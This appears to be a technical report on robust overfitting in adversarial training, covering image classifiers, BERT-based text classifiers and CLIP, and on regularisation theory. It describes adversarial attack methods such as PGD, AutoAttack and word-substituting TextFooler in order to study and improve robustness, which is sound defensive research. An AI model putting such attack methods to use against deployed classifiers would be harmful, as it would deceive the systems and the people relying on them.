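# Long adversarial training without overfitting: the role of regularisation

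## What do adversarial training, overfitting and regularisation mean?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. The model learns from examples that an attack algorithm has altered, within a fixed limit, to make it fail. Researchers have studied the method most closely in image classifiers, where training past a certain point often leads to overfitting, meaning that the classifier becomes less robust on images it has not seen. Regularisation, a loose family of techniques that limit how closely a model can fit its training examples, is the obvious remedy to try.

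### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in this field, has ten labels, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images that the model never trains on. Each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier f has millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. A loss function L scores each prediction, and lower is better. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

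Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. Each update step computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss on a batch of images fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, about 391 steps for CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Large steps make quick progress but keep the weights from settling, so practitioners cut the learning rate on a schedule. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the late decline is a general phenomenon. Their CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

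### Training against an attacker

An accurate classifier can still be fragile. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. When they altered each image with a single gradient step, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, δ. Researchers limit its size with a norm (a way of measuring size) and a perturbation budget, ε (the maximum size allowed). For images, they commonly use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, with ε = 8/255. The attacker can then change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under attack within the budget, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an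 attack.

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum, a form with roots in the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the robust loss, the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image with a permitted perturbation. The outer minimum is over the network's weights, which are chosen to make the average robust loss on the n training images as low as possible. A very low average means that no permitted perturbation fools the network on those images. Overfitting is possible because this doesn't guarantee a low robust loss on new images.

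Computing the inner maximum exactly is out of reach at this scale, so training uses an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and then repeats one move:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, +ε)

The gradient here is taken with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. Its sign shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss, and the attack moves every value by α in the direction that raises it. The clip is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. Suppose α = 2/255 and the attack has so far raised one colour value by 7 levels. Another upward step makes the increase 9, and the clip reduces it to 8. Training usually uses ten such steps, two more than a value needs to cross its whole permitted range.

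The training program then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as it would on an ordinary one. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the case for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with very similar losses. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy after normal training.

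TRADES, the best-known variant, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust errors into images that the classifier gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The loss has a term for each. In the notation of Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the loss on one image is

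CE(f_θ(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x′))

where CE is cross-entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's answer on the attacked image x′ has moved from its answer on the clean one. The second term does not involve the label at all. The weight β sets the exchange rate between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy went from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy from 91.3% down to 81.7%.

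Any attack that misses the worst perturbation makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. If a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (one with a loss that ignores the scale of the network's outputs), FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 by over ten percentage points. It is still a popular way to measure robustness, according to *Reducing information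 dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). The choice of attack matters especially for long training runs, because plain PGD can fail on a network that grows overconfident late in training. A flat robust accuracy curve is therefore better evidence of stability when measured with AutoAttack than with PGD.

### Three quantities that people confuse

Discussions of overfitting often conflate three quantities: the generalisation gap (robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on new ones), the best–final gap (the fall in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last) and the final robust accuracy. These can change independently. The three runs below are invented. Each cell under an epoch gives robust accuracy in per cent on training images, then on test images.

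| Run | Epoch 50 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 150 | Epoch 200 | Generalisation gap at the end | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 / 42 | 65 / 48 | 82 / 51 | 90 / 52 | 38 | 0 |
| B | 48 / 42 | 58 / 52 | 65 / 49 | 70 / 46 | 24 | 6 |
| C | 36 / 35 | 38 / 37 | 39 / 38 | 40 / 38 | 2 | 0 |

Run A ends with an enormous generalisation gap, but no epoch reduced its accuracy, and stopping early would have left it less accurate. Run B has a smaller gap but loses six points of robust accuracy after epoch 100. Run C has almost no gap and no decline, but it is the worst classifier of the three. An extreme version of C is a network that gives every image the same label. On ten equally common classes, its accuracy stays at 10% however long it trains and whatever the attack.

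A is also overfitting in the everyday sense. The chapter *Generalization* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the word for fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. In this report, "overfitting" means what happens in B, where robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises. The full name is robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also distinguishes it from the broader problem that robust test error can stay high when training error is low.

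The best–final gap can overstate how much a model declines during training. Rice and colleagues averaged the last five epochs to get the final figure, but their best figure comes from a single checkpoint, which scored highest partly by chance. In one of their runs, which used extra unlabelled images, the gap was 6.9 points, and they attributed most of it to fluctuations between epochs. A gap of about one point may therefore not reflect any decline.

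Catastrophic overfitting is unrelated to robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It occurs when training replaces PGD with a one-step attack that needs less computation. The network learns to resist that attack, but a stronger one defeats it, even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, and only on new images. Catastrophic overfitting remains an active problem, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) offers a new account of it.

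### What counts as regularisation

In older writing, "regularisation" meant only a penalty added to the loss, λΩ(θ), where Ω measures the complexity of the weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. Weight decay, the standard case, penalises the squared size of the weights, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset its penalty. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) widened the term to any supplementary technique that aims to make a model do better on new data.

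Regularisation covers many techniques. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it in place of the latest weights. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) gives a clear example from non-adversarial training of a deepfake detector. It reports that over the last stretch of training, the loss on training images fell by 78%, while the latest weights' loss on validation images roughly doubled. The averaged weights did not overfit. Label smoothing softens the training targets, for example from 100% confidence in "cat" to 90%. Other forms of smoothing discourage the network's output from changing sharply between neighbouring inputs. Data augmentation crops, flips, masks or blends the training images so that the network is rarely trained on the same image twice.

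Kukačka and colleagues define regularisation by what a technique is intended to do, so their definition is a poor guide to results. They list training on adversarial examples as a regulariser, which means that every run that suffers robust overfitting was already regularised. Adding more regularisation doesn't always help either. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) tested a range of techniques on ten datasets with two kinds of network, without an adversary, and found that many combinations did harm. Penalty terms helped only on numerical data, and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) helped only on images.

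Early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data, is also a form of regularisation. Opperman and colleagues trace it to work by Morgan and Bourlard in 1989. Fewer training steps give the weights less opportunity to fit the peculiarities of the training set, and in some simple models statisticians have proved close links between stopping early and adding a penalty. But early stopping works by discarding the later part of the run, so it doesn't show whether that part can be made harmless.

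A training schedule can also include early stopping without it being obvious. The published description of TRADES specifies 100 epochs of training, with the first learning rate cut at epoch 75. Rice and colleagues noticed that the public code stops after 76 epochs, which gave the best checkpoint of the whole run in their reproduction. A short run may therefore show no decline because it ended before one began.

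### How long is a long run?

The length of training can be measured by the number of update steps or by the number of times each training image is used, and the two usually rise together. On a fixed dataset, training for 400 epochs uses every image 400 times, though PGD computes a new perturbation each time.

With extra data, a model can train for more steps without repeating each example as often. Wang and colleagues added up to 50 million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10 but still counted 50,000 images as an epoch. In their runs with 20 million generated images, each epoch drew 10,000 images from the original set and 40,000 from the generated one. After 400 epochs, such a run has taken as many steps as a run of the same batch size on the original data alone, but it has used each original image about 80 times instead of 400, and the average generated image less than once. If long training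 does harm by repeating the same examples, this run should be less exposed to that harm than its number of steps suggests. A theoretical guarantee of stability (a bound on how much any one training example can alter the result) that holds for unlimited steps on a fixed dataset is stronger, because it covers repeats as well.

The decline is still a problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. The claim under test is that adversarial training can continue for many steps and many repeats without lowering robust accuracy on new data, provided that the regularisation is adequate. If "adequate" just means "enough to prevent the decline", the claim is true by definition and useless. To be useful, it has to specify a kind and strength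 of regularisation that someone could choose before the run starts, and the final classifier has to be better than run C's.

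## What happens when a robust image classifier is trained past its best point?

In ordinary image classification, practitioners often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models and found that this habit is not safe in adversarial training.

Their main CIFAR-10 run trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, against a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and peaked at 56.8% soon afterwards. Although the loss on attacked training images kept falling, robust test accuracy was down to 48.6% by the end of the run, which means the network classified about 820 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack than at its peak.

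Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% between the same two points, so it did not reveal the loss of robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* helps explain how clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls. It follows the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The final network still classified most of these images correctly when they were unaltered, but with less margin for error, and its accuracy on them dropped steeply as the perturbation grew.

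### Other datasets and budgets

Rice and colleagues found a decline on all four datasets they tried, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels, and ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits the total size of a perturbation but lets an attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. All accuracies below are percentages.

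| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Best–final gap | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
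| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, unclear | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 → 36.8 |

The ImageNet declines are the largest and the hardest to interpret. These runs continued training two publicly released robust models rather than starting from scratch. The ℓ∞ model's robust accuracy first rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell to 14.5%. It varied so much between epochs that the final figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean accuracy also fell heavily, unlike on CIFAR-10, so the problem in these runs was probably broader than a loss of robustness.

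The ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is also uncertain. The March 2020 preprint gives it as 76/255 in the results table and 128/255 in the text, while the appendix describes an attack with a budget of 3. Rice and colleagues did not resolve the conflict between the first two figures in the version published at ICML that July. The attack in the appendix moves in steps of 0.5, which would suit a budget of 3 but would overshoot 76/255 (about 0.3) in a single step. The budget was therefore most likely 3, so the 5.2% in the table cannot safely be compared with other results at 76/255.

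### Is the learning rate to blame?

The peak on CIFAR-10 came just after the learning rate dropped, so the sudden drop seemed a likely cause of the decline that followed. Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs for 500 epochs. The others followed a straight line, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rose to 0.2 and then fell to zero. Robust accuracy still peaked and then declined, though more smoothly, and none of the four reached as high a peak as the sudden drop did. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding the problem, with its best checkpoint near the end of 200 epochs. When they extended it to 300 epochs, both the best and the final accuracy got worse.

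The SVHN runs suggest that the decline in robust accuracy depends more on a low learning rate than on the drop to it. They started at 0.01, a tenth of the usual rate, and robust accuracy began to fall before any cut (after the ninth epoch in the ℓ2 run). Rice and colleagues think the rate was already below the threshold at which the decline sets in. If so, lowering the rate to the same level more gradually should not help. Tuning the size of the drop did not prevent the decline. On the ResNet-18, cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the peak from 53.3% to 54.0%, but accuracy still fell afterwards.

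One run with a cyclic schedule did finish at its peak. It used a one-step attack and lasted only 50 epochs, and its final robust accuracy of 46.8% was about the same as that of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run (46.3%). The network was undertrained with fewer epochs and the decline returned with more, so limiting the schedule to 50 epochs was another form of early stopping.

### Do bigger networks avoid it?

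Another possible explanation was double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets bigger. This pattern is one reason practitioners expect very large networks to do well even when they fit the training data perfectly. Longer training, like a bigger network, allows more complicated patterns to be fitted, so the late decline in performance might be the part of the same curve where test error rises before falling again.

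Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths. They saw double descent as width increased, but every network also lost robust accuracy late in training. The main result came from a network with a width factor of 10, meaning ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. Doubling the factor to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, but the wider network still lost seven percentage points between its best and final accuracy. Width and training time therefore have different effects, and double descent in width does not explain the late loss of accuracy.

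These runs cannot rule out a recovery after several hundred more epochs, but the evidence from longer runs is discouraging. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that training for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 gave 0.64 points less robust accuracy than training for 200. With extra training data, 800 epochs gave 1.43 points less than 400. The paper recommends balancing the number of epochs against other settings, such as the strength of weight decay.

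### Early stopping in practice

Early stopping requires a way to pick the best checkpoint without using the test set, which should play no part in training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. Its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

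A fall of five or eight percentage points in accuracy is easy to see with a sample of 1,000 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, too large to separate two good checkpoints reliably, but choosing the worse of two nearly equal checkpoints loses little accuracy. The method requires setting aside 2% of the training data and running extra attacks.

Early stopping also affects comparisons between training methods. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over plain PGD training came from comparing a TRADES model stopped near its peak with a PGD model trained past its peak. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% with plain PGD training when they stopped at the best checkpoint and used the same network design and 20-step attack.

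TRADES also declined when trained for 200 epochs, from 55.9% to 49.4%. Part of that drop may come from a difference in measurement. Under the paper's own, slightly stronger attack, the best checkpoint scored 55.0%, and the appendix reports the same final figure of 49.4%. On that comparison the drop is 5.6 points, which is still substantial.

### When the decline is small or absent

Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with two networks and two schedules, and performance declined in every combination except the smaller network on the original 100-epoch schedule. They attribute this exception to the network's limited capacity and the short schedule, so it is weak evidence that TRADES itself can remain stable over long training.

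The size of the decline also depends on the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255. The decline was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger budgets. This fits with long ordinary training being safe, since ordinary training is adversarial training with a budget of zero.

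Theory gives some support for the same dependence. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a simplified vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and learns which of them to attend to. It shows that the network can reach almost zero robust loss on its training data and still have a small robust error on new data. With small perturbations, training stays close to ordinary training. Moderate perturbations disable the attention mechanism, which leaves the network effectively linear, and large ones cause significant error on new data. The proof covers a much simpler model than the networks used in practice, so it does not establish whether 8/255 on CIFAR-10 counts as large.

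A few long runs at 8/255 have stayed stable. They used distillation, in which a network learns to match another network's output probabilities as well as, or instead of, the original labels. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), plain adversarial training lost 7.0 points between the best checkpoint and the last, while a tuned form of distillation lost 0.4. *AdvFunMatch* (2023) combines distillation with strong data augmentation and reports no decline even at 1,000 epochs. So training for many epochs is not enough to cause the decline.

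### Sudden collapse under one-step attacks

Catastrophic overfitting looks quite different on a learning curve. The standard one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) explains that FGSM's single large step explores the permitted perturbations only coarsely.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. A repeat with more frequent checkpoints narrowed the collapse to about 75 batches. The training loss barely changed during the collapse, and clean accuracy rose. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was 86% when the ten-step attack succeeded almost every time, so anyone who used the weaker attack to choose a checkpoint could have picked a network with almost no robustness.

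The paper attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that hardly changes the training loss. Along a straight line between a running average of the weights and the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost about 70–77% of its robustness. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, which suggested resetting the network to them when its accuracy on held-out images drops under PGD. With this reset, one fast training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs no longer did so. The reset failed for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

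Other remedies change the attack. *SORA* (2026) lists random starting points and adaptive step sizes among the main approaches, and You and Lee add several penalties that keep the loss smooth around each image. Preventing the collapse does not prevent the slower decline. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 200 epochs, an initial step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided this, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. If robust accuracy falls during one-step training, either problem could therefore be the cause. A strong attack on the training images can distinguish them, because only catastrophic overfitting would show there.

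### Language models

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the gradual decline in text classifiers built on BERT and DeBERTa, which learn general patterns of language before being adapted to a particular task. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the training attack shifts the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Zhu and Rao tried three adversarial training methods for up to 100 epochs on SST-2, a set of about 67,000 short texts labelled positive or negative. With all three, the robust training loss approached zero within a few epochs, and the robust test loss rose from the start.

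A rising loss is weaker evidence than falling accuracy that a classifier is getting worse, because the loss can rise without any more answers being wrong. If a model's probability for the correct label drops from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the answer is wrong both times. Zhu and Rao report robust accuracy during training only as curves from one run per setting, and their main argument is about the loss. Their results show that these models memorise attacked examples and become more confidently wrong on new ones, but are less clear about how many more answers become wrong.

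Moderate dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not stop the test loss from rising. Very heavy dropout did, but robust accuracy stayed low, much as in run C above. Weight decay did not help either. Flooding worked best. It replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b for a chosen level b. Once the loss falls below b, further training pushes it back up, so the model never fits its examples completely. With b = 0.1, the robust test loss stayed flat and accuracy under PGD improved.

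Flooding helped less consistently against TextFooler, an attack that replaces actual words. It improved robust accuracy in four of six combinations of model and training method, for example from 8.9% to 11.9%, but lowered it by 3.3 and 4.5 points in the other two, both of which used the training method TAVAT. Stability against the training attack did not reliably extend to the kind of attack a text classifier would face in use.

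### Vision-language models

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found a related problem in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the fixed wording with a few learned vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning learns those vectors from attacked images. The researchers split the classes in each of 11 datasets into base classes for training and new classes held back for testing, and trained the model on 16 images of each base class.

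Standard adversarial prompt tuning raised the accuracy under attack of a CLIP model that already had some robustness from 14.6% to 27.4% on the base classes, but lowered it from 16.1% to 11.0% on new classes, averaged over 11 datasets with ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy on new classes fell on nine of the datasets. Training lasted 50 epochs on ImageNet, where the fall was 1.2 points, and 200 on the other datasets, but the datasets differ in too many ways for this to show the effect of training length. A run on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, gives better evidence. The robust loss on new classes rose as training continued, while the loss on base classes stayed stable.

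The tuned CLIP model kept its robustness on new images of the classes it had trained on but lost robustness on classes it had never trained on, so this is not robust overfitting in the sense used here. Its accuracy on unattacked images of the new classes also fell, from 42.2% to 30.1%. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling their effect "robust generalization overfitting", and attribute it to the learned vectors relying on shortcuts that work only for the training classes. Their method, which trains decoy prompts to absorb such shortcuts, raised robust accuracy on the new classes to 15.7%, slightly below the level before any tuning.

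## Why can a regularised model be trained indefinitely?

The case for regularisation is clearest in models much simpler than deep networks, trained without an attacker. In some of them, a penalty on the weights determines the solution that training converges to, so a run of a million steps produces practically the same model as a run of a thousand. However, the penalty limits how much the model learns from the signal as well as how much it fits the noise.

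### Least squares with and without a penalty

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of features x. Least squares picks the weights w that minimise the squared error on n training examples, (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)². This loss is quadratic in w, so the axes can be rotated to make gradient descent act on each direction independently, as if each were a problem with a single weight. The curvature s of a direction measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and it is larger in directions where the training features vary more.

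Write ŵ for the weight at the bottom of the bowl in one direction. A step of gradient descent with learning rate α is

w ← w − αs(w − ŵ)

so each step multiplies the remaining distance to ŵ by 1 − αs. If the weight starts at zero, the fraction of ŵ that the model has fitted after t steps is

1 − (1 − αs)^t

which tends to 1 as long as αs lies between 0 and 2. Ridge regression adds the penalty (λ/2)w², which is weight decay under its statistical name. The step becomes

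w ← w − α[s(w − ŵ) + λw]

The pull of the data and the pull of the penalty cancel where s(ŵ − w) = λw, at a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way to ŵ. Each step multiplies the distance to this resting point by 1 − α(s + λ), so the fraction fitted after t steps is

[s/(s + λ)] · [1 − (1 − α(s + λ))^t]

and it stops at s/(s + λ) however long training continues. A direction with s much larger than λ loses almost nothing, while one with s much smaller than λ loses nearly everything.

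Suppose α = 1 and λ = 0.1, and there are two directions, a strong one with s = 1 and a weak one with s = 0.01.

| Steps | Strong, no penalty | Weak, no penalty | Strong, λ = 0.1 | Weak, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.909 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

For about the first ten steps, the two runs fit the weak direction similarly. After that, the unpenalised run continues until it fits the direction completely, while the penalised run stays at 0.091.

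### When the penalty helps

Fitting the weak direction completely also fits noise, because ŵ is estimated from noisy data. If the noise in y has variance σ², ŵ varies around the true weight with variance σ²/(ns), which is 100 times larger in the weak direction than in the strong one. Suppose the true weights are 1 in the strong direction and 0 in the weak one, so everything the model fits in the weak direction is noise.

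Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, set out the standard formula for the resulting prediction error, meaning the average squared error on new data apart from the noise in the new labels. If new data vary in the same way as the training data, long training without a penalty gives an error of 2σ²/n, one σ²/n from each direction. With λ = 0.1 the error is

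(0.1/1.1)² + (σ²/n)·[(1/1.1)² + (0.01/0.11)²] ≈ 0.0083 + 0.835·σ²/n

The 0.0083 is bias, the cost of shrinking a true weight of 1 to 0.909. The rest is variance, which the penalty has more than halved. The penalty therefore lowers the long-run error only if σ²/n is above about 0.007. With σ² = 1, that means fewer than about 140 training examples. With more data than that, this particular penalty does more harm than good. (The threshold depends on the aim. For accurate weights rather than accurate predictions, errors in the weak direction count in full, and the penalty helps as soon as σ²/n exceeds about 0.00008.)

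The strength of the penalty matters at least as much as its presence. The table below shows where training settles for the same two directions, with σ² = 1 and n = 100.

| Penalty λ | Fitted in strong direction | Fitted in weak direction | Long-run prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0200 |
| 0.03 | 0.971 | 0.250 | 0.0109 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0166 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.020 | 0.1156 |

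Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 0.03 nearly halves the error, while a penalty of 0.5 makes it almost six times as large because the model can no longer fit the direction that matters. The model with the larger penalty is stable over long training but performs poorly, like run C in the earlier invented example.

The unpenalised run is a small example of overfitting. Its error rises from 0.0100 after one step to 0.0140 after 100 and 0.0200 after 1,000, while its training loss falls throughout. The run with λ = 0.03 also starts at 0.0100 but ends only slightly higher, at 0.0109. The penalty therefore limits the late rise in error without eliminating it, and the limit is low if λ is well chosen.

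Ali and colleagues derive the best λ for the case where the true weights are random with no preferred direction. It is σ²p/(nr²), where p is the number of weights and r² is the expected sum of their squares, so it rises with the noise and falls with the amount of data. In the two-direction example, this formula gives λ = 0.02 and a long-run error of 0.0111, very close to the best that any λ achieves. This is about as good a definition of "adequate" regularisation as the subject offers, but practitioners rarely know σ² or r² before the run and usually have to tune λ on held-out data.

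The best explicit penalty, λ, is sometimes zero. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes ridge regression by an effective penalty, which is λ plus the summed curvature of the weakest directions divided by the number of examples. If there are very many weak directions, the second term can provide enough regularisation by itself. With 100 examples, 10,000 directions of curvature 0.0001 act roughly like a penalty of 0.01, because the noise spreads so thinly over them that it barely affects any prediction. This effect, known as benign overfitting, is one explanation of why large models in ordinary training can fit their data completely without getting worse.

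### Early stopping as a fading penalty

The table of steps also shows why stopping early resembles a penalty. For a weak direction, 1 − (1 − αs)^t is close to αts in the early steps, and s/(s + λ) is close to s/λ. These agree if

λ ≈ 1/(αt)

Ten steps at α = 1 should behave like a penalty of 0.1. In the weak direction they do, since the ten steps fit a fraction of 0.096 and the penalty fits 0.091. In strong directions, both fractions are near 1.

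The match is not exact. Ali and colleagues compared early stopping at time t, using infinitely small steps so that the fraction fitted is 1 − e^(−st), with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. Early stopping never leaves a larger fraction unfitted than ridge does, so its bias is no worse. The fraction it fits is at most 1.2985 times ridge's. Variance depends on the square of the fraction fitted, so the total error is at most 1.69 times ridge's at every stopping time. This bound holds for any true weights when the error is measured in the weights or in predictions on the training inputs, but for predictions on new inputs they proved it only on average over random true weights. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the errors of the two methods, each at its best setting, differed by 0.4%, much less than the bound allows.

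They also found an exact version of the correspondence, in which the weights after t steps solve a penalised problem with a separate penalty for each direction, s/[(1 − αs)^(−t) − 1]. In the weak direction of the example, that penalty is 0.095 after 10 steps, 0.0058 after 100 and about 0.0000004 after 1,000. The penalty from early stopping therefore shrinks as training continues, and disappears if training continues indefinitely.

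On accuracy alone, this theory gives little reason to prefer a fixed penalty. Wu and colleagues compared early-stopped gradient descent with ridge regression across a broad class of linear regression problems, including ones where the true weights have a preferred direction. With a suitable stopping time, the error of gradient descent is at most a constant factor times that of ridge, and on some problems it falls much faster as data accumulate, even when ridge uses the best λ. In the two-direction example, ten steps without a penalty leave an error of 0.0101, compared with 0.0166 for the matching penalty of 0.1, because stopping early shrinks the weights less in the strong direction. With a fixed penalty, however, nobody has to stop the run at the right moment.

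The resemblance extends beyond squared error. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) reports that, for any smooth convex loss, the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the matching penalised weights and point within 45 degrees of them. This match is loose, but it holds throughout training.

When a linear classifier separates its training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the loss has no minimum for training to reach. Adding any positive penalty creates exactly one minimum, which gives training a definite endpoint.

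### Uniform stability

Least squares is unusual in having a formula for every step. For other losses, the main method is to ask how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) turned this question into a measure called uniform stability, defined by deleting an example. Most later work replaces an example instead, which can at most double the change.

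Write ℓ(w; z) for the loss of weights w on an example z, and A(S) for the weights that algorithm A produces from training set S. The algorithm is κ-uniformly stable if

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ κ

for every example z and every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. The average is over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order of the examples.

Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap, measured here in loss rather than accuracy. The expected test loss is the average loss of A(S) on a fresh example z′. The expected training loss equals the average loss on z′ of a model retrained with z′ in place of a training example zᵢ, because zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution. The two models' training sets differ in only one example, so the gap is at most κ.

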